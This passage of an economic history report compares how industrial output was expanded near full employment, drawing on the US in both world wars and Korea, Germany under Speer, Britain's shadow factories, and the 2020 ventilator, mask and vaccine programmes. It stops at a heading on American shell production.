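| Aluminium | 189 | 318 | 561 (1943) | 19% | 47% |
| Industrial chemicals | 175 | 238 | 337 (1944) | 32% | 58% |
| Rubber products | 144 | 152 | 206 (1944) | 42% | 49% |
| Steel | 171 | 190 | 202 (1943) | 70% | 88% |

(Losman and colleagues print 1,842 for aircraft in 1943. This is almost certainly a misprint, since Tassava gives 2,842 for the same index.)

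Steelmakers could relight old furnaces, but weapons needed new tools and often new buildings, so their output grew later.

The share of the weapons increase that came before full employment depends heavily on when full employment is dated. Gordon and Krenn put the economy at its normal capacity just before Pearl Harbor. By then, only about a tenth to a fifth of the rise in aircraft, ships and ammunition had occurred. But unemployment did not fall below 5 percent until 1942, and if full employment arrived during that year, the share could be anywhere up to a half or slightly more. The indexes are annual averages, so they can't give a more precise figure.

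In November 1941, *The Business Situation*, in the Commerce Department's monthly *Survey of Current Business*, observed that total output could still expand but that supplies of some non-defence goods would have to contract.

The early period's share is even smaller when measured by cumulative spending instead of the annual rate. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, notes that less than 5 percent of real military spending from 1940 to 1945 had taken place by Pearl Harbor. In the first table, war output in 1941 is 18 percent of its 1943 rate. The cumulative share is lower because the years of highest spending make up most of the total.

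Slack still mattered, because output is the last stage of a ramp and much of the preparation happened while people were still looking for work. The country spent roughly $14.5 billion on factory construction between 1940 and 1942, about two-fifths of it before 1942. The aircraft industry had started even earlier, on British and French orders in 1939 and 1940.

A bomber finished in 1943 might therefore come from a plant begun in 1941, when construction workers were easy to find. Its steel could come from a furnace that was idle in 1938. But the people who assembled it had mostly left other jobs or had not been looking for work before the war. Classifying the bomber by its completion in a year of full employment misses the earlier contribution of idle resources, but crediting it entirely to those resources ignores the need to draw workers from elsewhere.

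Perhaps 15 percent of the rise in the annual rate of war output had happened by 1941, but a considerably larger share of the capacity for the later output dates from the slack years.

### More aircraft from the same hours and floor space

Higher productivity is the hardest source to isolate. A plant that makes more aircraft per worker may have learned to work better, but it may also have new machines, longer runs of one model or more parts from subcontractors. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) uses unusually good data, because the Army's air force made every aircraft manufacturer file detailed monthly reports and frequently audited them.

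Between January 1942 and the wartime peak, the aircraft industry's hours worked and floor space in use each rose about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft it produced rose 3.5-fold. This suggests that each combined unit of labour and floor space produced about 40 percent more aircraft. By this rough measure, added labour and plant explain nearly three-quarters of the proportional rise in output, and productivity explains the rest.

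But aircraft also became much heavier as production moved towards four-engined bombers. Measuring output by the total weight of aircraft instead of their number, Ilzetzki puts the productivity gain at roughly 250 percent. Productivity would then account for more of the expansion than the extra labour and floor space. Weight is a crude adjustment, but it was the usual one at the time, and a heavy bomber clearly takes more work to build than a trainer. The true gain is probably between the two figures.

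Longer operating hours raised output at first, but not in 1943. At the end of 1942, the median airframe plant used its capacity for about 87 hours a week (52 percent of all hours), up from about 60 (35 percent) in normal times. The figure then fell through 1943, even as output surged. In the equation *E = K × h × q × s*, the share of available hours run (*h*) was falling while output per plant-hour (*q*) rose.

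#### Did demand cause the gains?

Economists have long known that aircraft plants used less labour per plane as they built more planes, and they usually attribute this to learning by doing. Ilzetzki points out that the cause could run the other way, because the government sent more orders to plants it expected to deliver. He finds that production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive than others over the preceding year.

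He therefore needed changes in demand that were unrelated to a particular plant's performance. His sample has 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 plant-model combinations. He sorts the aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. To predict demand for each production line, he uses the monthly output of the same type of aircraft at all other plants.

The argument is that military strategy determined how many bombers the country wanted compared with fighters. Demand for fighters rose early because Britain needed them, and again in 1943, when heavy losses showed that bombers needed escorts. The army might prefer Boeing to Douglas because Boeing was more efficient, but it would not replace bombers with transport planes, however productive the transport factory was.

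Ilzetzki then compares how productivity changed on lines that received more or less of this predicted demand. He measures labour by the hours that went into the last plane delivered each month, including hours spent on parts outside the plant, so a company could not look more productive just by outsourcing. He also adjusts for floor space and the plant's operating hours.

He finds that a 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. If the same ratio held for the whole industry, a 3.5-fold increase in demand would raise productivity by about 50 percent, slightly more than the 40 percent implied by the count of aircraft. But the study compares production lines with each other and removes any change that affected all of them in the same month, so it can't establish the effect on the industry as a whole.

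The method may overstate the effect of demand, because plants that made the same type of aircraft could learn from each other, as Boeing, Douglas and Vega did when they all built the B-17. High bomber output elsewhere might then raise a plant's productivity directly, and some of the estimated effect would come from shared knowledge. This seems unlikely to account for the whole result.

#### Plants that were already busy

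More surprisingly, extra demand raised productivity 60 to 100 percent more in plants already close to their limits than in plants with room to spare. For example, if extra orders raised productivity by 0.25 percent in a plant with slack, they would raise it by 0.4 to 0.5 percent in a busy one.

Ilzetzki measures how busy a plant was by how many hours it ran, how many hours each employee worked, whether local wages were high, and whether officials had classed the area as short of labour. The result is similar on all four measures. He calls the effect "learning by necessity". A plant already running long hours has more to gain from changing how it works than one that can still fill empty shifts.

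Busy plants with high demand were more likely to move from near-handmade production to assembly lines with standard, interchangeable parts, although Ilzetzki describes this evidence as suggestive. They also moved about 10 percent of their production hours to feeder plants within six months of a rise in demand, while plants with spare capacity did not increase their outsourcing. Busy plants also did better at limiting absenteeism and resignations.

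Part of what looks like higher productivity at the busiest plants therefore depended on other factories, which needed workers and machines to do the outsourced work. A single company short of capacity can hand work to a supplier, but this is harder when every supplier is equally busy.

An earlier draft of the study, *Government Purchases and Plant-Level Productivity* (Ilzetzki, 2020), shows the contrast more directly. Plants with slack met new orders by raising their utilisation, while constrained plants met them by raising productivity. Plants already running long hours showed little sign of responding by adding floor space faster than labour. The constrained plants were older on average, but Ilzetzki finds that age does not explain the result.

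#### Lower productivity after the war

Field finds that productivity in American manufacturing fell by 0.55 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after growing by 3.25 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. Like Ilzetzki, he measures total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by changes in labour and capital.

His calculation is simple. Manufacturing output grew by 1.98 percent a year over the period. Labour input grew by 1.94 percent and capital by 3.90 percent. Field gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3, so together they should have raised output by about 2.5 percent a year:

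**1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94 + 0.3 × 3.90) ≈ −0.55**

By 1948 the same combination of labour and capital produced about 4 percent less than in 1941. Other parts of the economy did better, including railways, utilities, and retail and wholesale trade, which had received little new capital during the war.

Field argues mainly against Robert Gordon, who co-wrote the study of 1939–41 and later claimed that the war had permanently raised American productivity. Gordon reasons that people do not forget what they have learned. Field replies that much of the knowledge was too specific to be useful afterwards. Most wartime production lines had closed by the time Japan surrendered, and some new methods only made sense because of wartime shortages. Builders who lacked steel, for example, developed wooden roof supports that they had little reason to use once steel was available again. Carmakers had also lost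 more than three years in which they could have become better at making cars.

Ilzetzki's and Field's findings are compatible. Ilzetzki measures how many aircraft particular production lines got from their labour and floor space during the war. Field measures the value of everything manufacturers produced before the main mobilisation and after demobilisation. He says he is not measuring from 1941 to 1943 or 1944, and he accepts that munitions makers achieved real productivity gains in those years. Ford could become far better at building B-24s between 1942 and 1944, but this would do little for its productivity in 1948, when it was making cars.

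The sources come closest to disagreeing about what lasted. Ilzetzki finds that plants with large wartime output took out more patents in the following decade, but only if they had been running close to capacity. This suggests that some of the learning survived in the aircraft industry. The finding is still compatible with a decline across manufacturing, because a few firms can keep what they learned while most have to retool again for peacetime products.

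## Ramps that began near full employment

Much of the American war output of 1943 came from plants that firms had begun building while millions were still looking for work, so even the growth after Pearl Harbor is an imperfect test of a ramp without slack. The American ramp of 1917–18, the German one from the late 1930s, and the American one during the Korean War are better tests because they began with few unemployed workers. However, they differed a lot in how much spare plant they had and how much their governments were willing to take from civilians.

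### The United States, 1917–18

In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia began placing orders with American factories soon after August 1914, when American industry was in a moderate slump. *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials* (Moore, 1944) reports that steelmakers used 63 percent of their capacity that year. Allied orders had taken up most of this slack by April 1917, when the United States declared war. Later estimates put unemployment at around 5 percent in 1917 and below 2 percent in 1918.

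The production indexes in England's *U.S. Industrial Mobilization 1918-1988* (1989) show how little room was left.

| 1914 = 100 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 117 | 139 | 138 | 137 |
| Mining | 109 | 126 | 133 | 134 |
| Industrial materials | 110 | 127 | 132 | 127 |
| Iron and steel | 137 | 182 | 192 | 189 |
| Railways | 107 | 124 | 136 | 142 |

Manufacturing output rose by 39 percent during two years of Allied orders and then stopped growing. It was slightly lower in 1918, with the country fully at war, than in 1916. A monthly index of basic industries that Moore reproduces peaked in May 1917, a month after the declaration of war, and was 16 percent lower the following January. Indexes like these rely heavily on materials, so they may miss some growth in finished weapons. But if factories as a whole were producing no more than before, most of the extra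 weapons must have replaced other goods.

Workers were scarce because the war cut the supply of them while it raised demand. Immigration fell from 1.2 million in 1914 to 110,000 in 1918, and the armed forces took about 16 percent of the male labour force. Some of those men were machinists. A machine-tool maker in Cincinnati, almost all of whose work was for the war, blamed its delays on losing skilled employees to the army. Firms bid for each other's workers, and some cities reported that their factories were replacing the equivalent of their whole workforce every week. From January to November 1918 a new federal employment service placed 2.6 million people in jobs, but England reports that industry wanted 7.8 million. (With turnover that high, many of those vacancies were probably the same job several times over.)

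The railways jammed before the factories did. They had cut spending on equipment and maintenance by almost 70 percent between 1911 and 1916, and then had to carry a record volume of goods to the Atlantic ports. In December 1917, 200 ships were waiting in New York harbour for cargo and fuel, while more than 44,000 loaded freight cars were backed up as far as Buffalo and Pittsburgh. President Wilson took over the railways that month. Shipments to military posts rose almost sevenfold between January and November 1918, but it still took twice as long to deliver an artillery shell as to make one.

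Some regions still had spare capacity. Government buyers went to firms they already knew, mostly in the Northeast, and by the autumn of 1917 many plants there had orders far beyond their capacity. Bernard Baruch, a financier who helped run the mobilisation, recalled that other regions had almost no war work and their ordinary business was often declining. The armed services made much the same mistake in 1941 and 1942.

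Very few of the heavy weapons arrived in time. The government ordered 50,000 artillery pieces and their ammunition at a cost of $4 billion, but only 143 of the guns reached American forces before the armistice of November 1918. It also ordered 23,405 tanks. The Army received 79 of them, all after the fighting ended, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Vawter 1983). American troops fought largely with French and British equipment.

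Hog Island, a government shipyard near Philadelphia, had the same problem on a larger scale. Builders began work in the autumn of 1917 on what was then the world's largest shipyard, with 50 slipways. The yard launched its first ship in August 1918 but delivered none until December, a month after the armistice, so all 122 ships it built came too late for the war.

A shortage of workers surely slowed the heavy-weapons programme, but even with slack it would have needed a longer war, as the United States was at war for only 19 months. Chrysler's tank plant in Detroit took about 18 months to reach its planned rate in 1940–42, when labourers were plentiful and the Army already had a contractor with a clear plan. In 1917, by contrast, the War Department had not worked out what it needed or when, which Vawter treats as the main cause of the delays. Car firms did deliver their Liberty aircraft engines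 before the armistice, by adapting plants and skills they already had.

Civilians bore the burden mainly through inflation, which exceeded 17 percent in both 1917 and 1918 on the official consumer index. They also faced crowded housing. The population of Akron, the centre of the tyre industry, tripled between 1910 and 1920, and at the end of the war the city had an estimated 12,000 more families than homes.

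### Germany before and under Speer

Germany had about six million unemployed at the start of 1933 and fewer than half a million by 1938. Its arms output kept growing for another six years. Historians long thought most of this growth came suddenly after February 1942, when Albert Speer became armaments minister.

German arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944 despite Allied bombing, according to the index that Speer's ministry prepared. Estimates by Wagenführ, an economist who published the wartime statistics, show that the number of workers making arms within Germany rose by only about 30 percent. Together, these figures imply that output per worker more than doubled. Historians credited Speer with cutting the number of weapon types, limiting design changes, stopping needless polishing and lacquering, and making firms share their methods. In May 1942 the government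 also told its buyers to replace cost-plus contracts with fixed prices, which let firms keep part of any savings.

Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) find several problems with this account in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*. If it were right, better organisation would explain most of the increase in output, which would be very encouraging for a country that starts without slack. Speer's staff used January and February 1942, when output was low, as the base for the index and calculated it only from then on, which left out the considerable growth between 1938 and 1940. They included weapons made in occupied countries, and arms output in occupied Poland alone nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. They also counted repaired aircraft, although repairing an aircraft takes far less work than building one.

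Budraß and colleagues then examined the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. Most of these firms added both plant and workers throughout the war. Their output per worker rose mainly before 1942, probably because of experience. The aircraft industry had used fixed-price contracts since 1937, so the 1942 change to such contracts made no difference to it.

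Firms had also started sharing methods early. In 1938 the government organised several existing aircraft companies around a single bomber, the Junkers Ju 88. Junkers made complete aircraft and taught the other firms to produce wings, fuselages and tail units or to do the final assembly. Together they built about 14,000 Ju 88s by September 1944. The American B-17 programme later spread one design over existing companies in a similar way.

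Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009) show that investment in aircraft capacity also began early, before the war, and was especially high in the war's first years. In the United States, a large new aircraft plant took about three years to reach its planned rate. At that pace, plants that German firms started in 1939 or 1940 would have reached full output in 1942 or 1943, regardless of who was minister.

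Aircraft made up about 40 percent of German arms production, but they are not an ideal test of Speer's reforms because the air ministry kept control of its own industry until March 1944. The reforms could have mattered more for tanks or ammunition. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, extend the argument to the whole arms industry. Their revised figures for output and productivity show no break in 1942. They find continuous expansion, with 1941 as the only unusual year, and conclude that Speer and his statisticians invented the miracle.

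I think they are right about 1942, but the last jump in aircraft production is harder to explain. Monthly output rose from 1,323 aircraft in February 1944 to 3,538 in September. The rise began just as Speer's ministry was taking over the industry. Part of it reflects a shift to small fighters, since the total weight of aircraft produced only doubled between February and July. February output was also low because Allied bombers had concentrated on aircraft factories. Even so, doubling output by weight in five months must have involved more than old investments coming into use.

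Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, measure the output of German metalworking, including civilian goods. Between 1936 and 1939, output rose by 55 percent and employment by 45 percent, so most of the growth came from adding workers. Between 1939 and 1944, output doubled, while employment rose by 35 percent and output per worker by about half. This gain was substantial, but it took five years and was much smaller than the one Speer's index implies.

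New machines account for more of the growth in Germany than in the United States. At the end of the war, American investigators found that Germany had more machine tools per worker than the United States, and they assumed that German firms had hoarded general-purpose machines to protect against inflation. Ristuccia and Tooze disagree, having matched German and American surveys of installed machines type by type. They found that the two countries used similar kinds of machines in different proportions, and that Germany was converging on the American pattern by 1945. German industry had evidently bought the machines for production.

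Germany did not have enough German workers for its war production. By 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war, roughly a quarter of the workforce, were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion. Concentration camp prisoners also worked in arms factories. Ristuccia and Tooze describe these workers as half-starved and brutalised, and for that reason treat the measured growth in output per worker as a lower bound. Aircraft firms also bought components and finished planes from factories in France, Denmark, the Netherlands and the Czech lands.

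This report treats Germany as having overcome its shortage of workers and plant by seizing both from other countries. The German ramp is therefore a poor guide to how far a fully employed country can expand production with its own population. It is better evidence that early investment and practice raised output for years after unemployment had ended.

### The United States, 1950–53

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. American unemployment averaged a little over 5 percent that year and about 3 percent from 1951 to 1953. Steelmakers were producing almost 97 million tons a year with a capacity of about 100 million. The government responded to the invasion with a programme meant to equip an army, build reserve factories and raise living standards at the same time.

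The idea came from NSC-68, a policy paper that officials prepared for President Truman two months before the invasion. NSC-68 predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to strike a decisive blow at the United States by 1954, and it recommended a large military build-up. It argued that the economy would grow and the armed forces would take part of the growth, so nobody's standard of living would have to fall. Vawter notes that the paper supported this by citing the rise in personal consumption of about a fifth between 1939 and 1944.

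The Second World War expansion was a weak precedent for 1950. It had started with about one worker in six unemployed. In 1950, a similar rise in output would have to come mostly from new capacity and higher productivity. Higgs also disputes that Americans consumed more during the war at all.

Charles E. Wilson, who ran the new Office of Defense Mobilization, set out goals in April 1951 of which supplying the war in Korea was only a small part. Industry was to supply the forces in Korea, American allies and a reserve for the first year of a full-scale war. It was also to build more production lines than it currently needed and expand basic industries such as steel and power. The civilian economy was to stay healthy throughout.

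| | Capacity in 1950 | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, million tons a year | 100 | 120 | 1954 |
| Aluminium, million tons a year | 0.75 | 1.5, later 1.7 | Mid-1954 |
| Electricity, million kilowatts | 64 | 116 | 1955 |

Officials started with basic industries because both weapons and civilian goods depend on them, and because they thought assembly plants would be easy to convert later if they had enough metal. But steel could run short before the new capacity was ready. Suppose civilians use 95 million tons of steel and the armed forces need another 15 million. A capacity of 120 million tons would cover both, but in 1951 capacity was still near 100 million, which would leave a shortage of about 10 million tons.

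Controls on materials and prices were supposed to cover this gap. The Defense Production Act of September 1950 let the president allocate materials, limit consumer credit, and control prices and wages. The government allocated some steel, copper and aluminium, though less completely than in the Second World War. Consumer prices were about 8 percent higher in 1951 than in 1950. Much of the rise came from panic buying before the government froze most prices and wages in January 1951. Prices rose by only about 2 percent in 1952.

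To get capacity built, the government again let firms deduct the cost of approved plants from their taxable profits over five years. It eventually approved $23.1 billion of these write-offs under 229 expansion goals. The programme was so popular that officials could not tell which projects had much to do with defence, and they suspended it for 60 days in late 1951. The government also promised to buy the output of risky projects, especially mines, and by January 1953 it had guaranteed more than $2.1 billion of commercial loans.

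#### Idle plants, busy firms

The country had few spare workers but plenty of spare plant. After 1945 the armed services kept many war factories in reserve and sold others on condition that the owner could return them to war production within 120 days. In 1948 the reserve included 158 standby plants, 234 plants sold on those terms and 182,000 machine tools, according to Shiman (1997) in *Forging the Sword*.

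These plants were much less ready than they looked. The services had left many machine tools in damp, unheated buildings, covered in heavy grease that workers could remove only by taking the machines apart. Ammunition plants were in especially bad condition after five years of neglect. The government spent more than $600 million reopening 60 of them, and they took 18 months to two years to reach a satisfactory production rate, about as long as Chrysler's new tank plant had needed from contract signing.

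Vawter cites an estimate that spending $10 million a year on maintenance for the five years before the war would have saved between $200 million and $300 million in repairs.

Conversion contributed much less than it had in 1942. Government planners had expected particular companies to make aircraft engines or the metal parts of shells, but many were fully occupied with civilian orders and did not want to switch. In 1942 the government had forced conversion by stopping car production. Truman would not go that far, because the civilian economy was doing well and he feared losing public support for a less popular war. As a result, almost no private firms were available to make metal parts for ammunition. In 1951 the Army set up new government-owned plants for this work in Pennsylvania and California, but they did not start production for nearly two years.

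Aircraft companies were willing to expand but cautious, because they remembered how quickly orders had vanished after 1945. The Air Force offered them idle government plants, such as a flood-damaged factory in Connecticut that the Avco Corporation repaired and enlarged to make aircraft engines. The Air Force refused to pay for new buildings where suitable space already existed and spent its money on modern machines instead. The companies financed almost three-quarters of the $1.085 billion spent on aircraft buildings, compared with less than 14 percent in the Second World War. They also subcontracted heavily, sometimes passing on more than half of an order.

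#### Machine tools, again

Machine tools were the main bottleneck for the second time in ten years, and this time the government had helped cause the shortage. After 1945 it sold its surplus tools at 15 cents on the dollar, which left toolmakers with few customers. By 1951, 34 toolmakers had closed, and the industry reportedly had a third of its capacity at the start of the Second World War. In 1950 new orders rose to six times their level a year earlier.

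The response was broader than in 1941. Officials stopped toolmakers from shipping to customers outside defence, with minor exceptions, and tried to keep the industry's workers out of the armed forces. The government ordered about 87,000 general-purpose tools, worth $1.2 billion, before it had buyers for them. It had sold all but 400 by the middle of 1958, so guaranteeing the orders cost it very little. It also bought 2,375 tools and leased them to toolmakers, who needed them to make more tools.

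This took about two years to work. By July 1952 the shortage had eased enough for the government to lift its ban on civilian sales, and by October it was worried about keeping toolmakers in business. Engineers and draftsmen who could design tooling for a new product were another early bottleneck. Vawter reports that the country had enough of them, but often in the wrong places.

#### What the programme produced

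Factories spent most of the first full year tooling up. Tank production rose only from 1,742 in 1950 to 2,232 in 1951, then reached 12,871 in 1953. Aircraft production rose from 2,600 in 1949 to 12,000 in 1953. Monthly aircraft output was more than 800 by July 1952, over three times the 1950 rate, and almost 1,000 by January 1953.

Protecting the civilian economy delayed deliveries to the armed services. Most of the new weapons were not ready when the fighting ended in July 1953, and many soldiers still had Second World War equipment. Commanders had to ration some howitzer and mortar shells, which caused a scandal in Congress. Slow production only partly explained the shell shortage. Artillery units in Korea fired far more than anyone had planned for, with 21 battalions using more than 300,000 rounds in one week of May 1951. Officials also kept telling the services to assume that the war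 would end soon, so the services kept ordering too little.

The programme was unusual in deliberately leaving spare capacity. Planners designed the new production lines to meet current needs on a single shift, so that two more shifts could be added in the same buildings in a full-scale war. Their capacity goals were 50,000 aircraft and 35,000 tanks a year. Output in 1953 was 24 percent of the aircraft goal and 37 percent of the tank goal. This is close to the third that one shift would provide, but it is unclear whether the lines could ever have reached the full rates.

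A committee under Harold Vance, a former president of the carmaker Studebaker, argued in January 1953 for keeping factories in reserve instead of large stocks of weapons. It estimated that spending $500 million in advance on slow-to-build equipment for aircraft plants would allow $18 billion of extra production in the first two years of a war. Weapons also go out of date much faster than the plants that make them. But the estimate depends on having enough workers to run the extra shifts. Starting in 1950, the country had needed about two years to get neglected plants running, and in a full-scale war the armed forces would have been recruiting from the same workforce.

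### Britain's shadow factories

Unemployment was higher in Britain at the start of its aircraft ramp than in any of these cases. In 1936 the Air Ministry began paying for "shadow factories", new plants that car companies such as Austin and Rover managed in addition to their own. The first group made aircraft engines designed by the Bristol Aeroplane Company. More than one in ten insured workers was unemployed then, so the car firms could staff the new plants without giving up much car production. Like the American ammunition plants of 1940, the shadow factories combined new buildings with idle workers and experienced managers.

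Spare labour did not make building or tooling quick. The largest shadow factory, at Castle Bromwich near Birmingham, was meant to make Spitfire fighters under the car manufacturer Lord Nuffield. Builders began work in the summer of 1938, but the plant did not deliver its first aircraft until June 1940, after the government had transferred it to the aircraft firm Vickers. In 1951, when American unemployment was 3 percent, new shell plants there also needed about two years to start production. Aircraft and shells are too different for a close comparison, but in both cases it took longer to get a new plant working than to find workers for it.

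### Growth rates and starting bases

American tank production grew by a multiple about 13 times as large in the Second World War as in the Korean War, but the starting points were very different. The figures below for the Second World War come from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, and those for the Korean War come from Shiman.

| | First year | Last year | Multiple | Added per year |
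|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, 1940–43 | 309 | 29,500 | 95 | 9,700 |
| Tanks, 1950–53 | 1,742 | 12,871 | 7 | 3,700 |
| Aircraft, 1939–44 | 5,865 | 96,379 | 16 | 18,100 |
| Aircraft, 1949–53 | 2,600 | 12,000 | 5 | 2,350 |

The number of tanks added each year is a fairer measure than the growth multiple, and by that measure the earlier ramp was less than three times as fast. For aircraft, however, counting planes added per year makes the gap look wider than comparing multiples does, because the industry was already larger in 1939 than in 1949. Neither measure accounts for the extra work needed to build a jet aircraft or a later tank, or for the 1950s planners' preference for spare capacity over maximum output.

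The German and American figures for metalworking need a similar correction, because the American industry was still depressed in 1939.

| Metalworking output, 1929 = 100 | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 103 | 82 |
| 1939 | 160 | 83 |
| 1944 | 325 | 382 |
| Multiple, 1939–44 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Multiple, 1929–44 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Measured from 1939, American output grew more than twice as much as German output, but measured from 1929, when both countries were at a peak, it grew only about 18 percent more. Most of the American lead over the war years was recovery from the Depression, which Germany had completed earlier.

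Another way to correct for the base is to measure each country's growth from roughly when it ran out of idle workers. German metalworking output doubled in the five years after 1939. American output stood at 190 in 1941 and also doubled, but in two to three years. The United States therefore still grew faster once its idle workers were employed, at about 26 percent a year to 1944 against 15 percent for Germany. It had important advantages in those years, including the plants it had started in 1940 and 1941 and the fact that it was not being bombed.

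Basic materials behaved differently. Moore finds that their output rose by 32 percent from 1914 to 1917 and by 35 percent from 1939 to 1942, although about 94 percent of the labour force had work in 1914 and only 84 percent in 1939. Moore warns that the 1914 employment figure is partly guesswork, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the comparison. The amount of idle plant was more similar, with steelmakers using 63 percent of their capacity in 1914 and 65 percent in 1939. For materials, then, idle plant seems to have mattered more than idle workers, which makes sense for industries that use a lot of equipment and relatively few workers. Output of materials also levelled off in both wars once the idle plant was in use. In the second, it hardly changed between 1941 and 1942.

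The Korean War ramp was slower than that of the Second World War partly because the government chose to devote a smaller share of output to defence. Defence rose from roughly 5 percent of national output in 1950 to about 14 percent in 1953, or 3 percentage points a year, compared with 15 points a year between 1941 and 1943. Total output grew by nearly 18 percent from 1950 to 1953, so non-defence output also rose, by about 6 percent. It had fallen by about 6 percent between 1941 and 1943, on the figures most favourable to the war economy.

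## Conversion and new plants since 2020

American unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to almost 15 percent in April, about the same as the standard estimate for 1940. It was below 4 percent two years later, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine set off a ramp in artillery shell production. The pandemic ramp therefore began with plenty of slack and the shell ramp with very little, but the products were so different that slack alone can't explain a difference in speed between the two ramps.

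The spare capacity in 2020 was also unusual. Lockdowns had closed factories that were in good working order a week earlier and that their owners expected to reopen soon, so nobody had to restore machines that had sat idle for ten years.

### Ventilators from closed car plants

American carmakers began closing their factories in the third week of March 2020. On 17 and 18 March, General Motors held its first calls with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker. General Motors (2020) reports that the partners delivered their first ventilators about a month later, to two hospitals in and near Chicago, and their 30,000th on 31 August. Workers built them in a converted car-electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

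GM says it filled the federal order in 154 days. Counting back from 31 August puts the start at 30 March, and the whole ramp took about five and a half months from the first call. According to Michigan Public (2020), the contract required just over 6,000 machines by the end of May and the rest by August. If GM kept to that schedule, it was making about 8,000 a month from June, which would put its time to rate at two to three months.

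Ford worked with General Electric to build a simpler ventilator at a parts factory in Ypsilanti, the town next to Willow Run. Ford was due to finish 50,000 by 13 July, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*. HealthDay's *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020) reported that Ford's and GM's orders were complete at the start of September, so Ford may have finished up to seven weeks late. Ford's contract price was about $6,700 per ventilator, compared with $16,300 for GM's.

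Britain's programme is better documented. *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, follows one design by Penlon, a small firm, through each step. Penlon normally made 40 to 50 machines a month. After the prime minister appealed to industry on 16 March, Penlon offered a simplified version of an anaesthesia ventilator it already sold. The government ordered 5,000 on 26 March and another 10,000 three days later. Ford, McLaren, Airbus, Siemens and others made sub-assemblies, and the first finished machines shipped on 13 April, four weeks after the appeal. Output rose in early May, and Penlon had produced about 11,700 by early July.

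British plants built only 197 cars in April 2020, so factory space was easy to find. Parts were much harder to get, because each Penlon machine needed 582 different components and suppliers of medical parts were busy with orders from all over the world. The partners worked out early which components would run short and placed very large orders for them. They say this moved them to the front of the queue.

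Regulatory approval was the other constraint. The British regulator estimated that approving a ventilator normally takes 18 to 24 months. An emergency authorisation shortened this to weeks, and the government took on legal liabilities that manufacturers would usually bear. Production still sped up only after the regulator had approved more of the assembly sites.

The approval process favoured firms that started from an existing product. The government supported designs from 17 participants, nine of them new, but ordered machines from only three, all of whom had adapted or scaled up designs they already had. The health department separately ordered 10,000 of one new design, a simpler breathing aid that doesn't take over the patient's breathing. Officials thought five of the rejected ventilators could have met the standard with more time. The government spent about £113 million on designs,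 parts and factory capacity for machines it never bought.

### Ready after the peak

The table shows where Britain's mechanical ventilators came from.

| | Mid-April peak | End of June | 3 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the health service | 9,100 | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| On loan from the private sector | 1,200 | – | – |
| Bought | 400 | 2,600 | 5,900 |
| Built through the emergency programme | 200 | 12,300 | 15,100 |
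| Total | 10,900 | 24,000 | 30,100 |

By August the converted factories had supplied more than twice as many machines as the government's buyers had, although the buyers started first. Buyers were competing with other governments for a limited stock. In late March the government paid about £9,000 each for 1,000 Chinese ventilators. On 4 April it ordered 2,700 more of the same model at about £50,000 each. (The second price includes transport, but that can't account for most of the difference.)

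At the April peak, however, the emergency programme had supplied fewer than 2 percent of the available machines. Hospitals didn't need more, because 43 percent of England's ventilator beds were empty on 14 April. By mid-September the government had sent hospitals only about 2,150 machines, roughly a tenth of those it had bought or built by August, and the rest were in warehouses.

Most American machines also arrived too late for the first wave. Shortly before GM finished, Reuters reporter Joseph White wrote that the federal stockpile held 108,000 ventilators and that 12,000 were deployed at hospitals. Doctors were by then putting fewer Covid patients on invasive ventilators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the government then cancelled deliveries of another 38,000.

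In early March, British officials feared they might need ventilators for 90,000 beds, but by 8 April they had cut that estimate to 6,200, so the factories can't fairly be blamed for making machines that nobody needed. Even so, they would have been too slow if the worst case had come true. In late March officials believed demand was doubling every three days. At that pace, it would have grown more than 600-fold in the four weeks between the prime minister's appeal and Penlon's first delivery. Meg Hillier, who chaired the parliamentary committee on public spending, told the BBC that the country had been "lucky".

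### Masks and vaccines

Masks reached users much sooner. China's planning agency reported that the country's factories made 116 million masks on 29 February 2020, 12 times as many as on 1 February. Capacity had risen only 5.2-fold, and the remaining factor of about 2.3 came from using it more fully. At the start of the month, the industry was running at under half of capacity, with many factories closed for the Lunar New Year or by the lockdown.

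In this report's terms, *K* rose about fivefold and *h* more than doubled within four weeks. Some of the new capacity was in converted factories. By mid-March the carmaker BYD said it was making 5 million masks a day on machines its own engineers had built. A mask machine is small and simple compared with most factory equipment, so a firm with good toolmakers could build its own instead of waiting to buy one. The shortage then shifted to melt-blown fabric, the filter layer inside the mask, and the state oil company Sinopec rushed to build new lines to make it.

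People use up masks daily, so every extra one was useful immediately, and factories could export them once the outbreak in China had eased. But ventilators that arrive after the peak mostly sit unused in storage.

Vaccine makers had less use for idle factories, because they needed clean rooms and staff who already knew how to run them. BioNTech, the German company that developed a Covid vaccine with Pfizer, announced in September 2020 that it would buy a working plant in Marburg from the drug company Novartis. The plant came with about 300 experienced employees. It began making the vaccine's active ingredient in February 2021. European regulators approved the site in late March, and the first doses left in April, seven months after the announcement. BioNTech planned for the plant to have a capacity of up to a billion doses a year.

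Marburg was therefore a conversion of a plant already in use, and it displaced whatever Novartis would have made there. Nearly all the doses were useful because they arrived while most European adults were still waiting for a first injection.

### American shells

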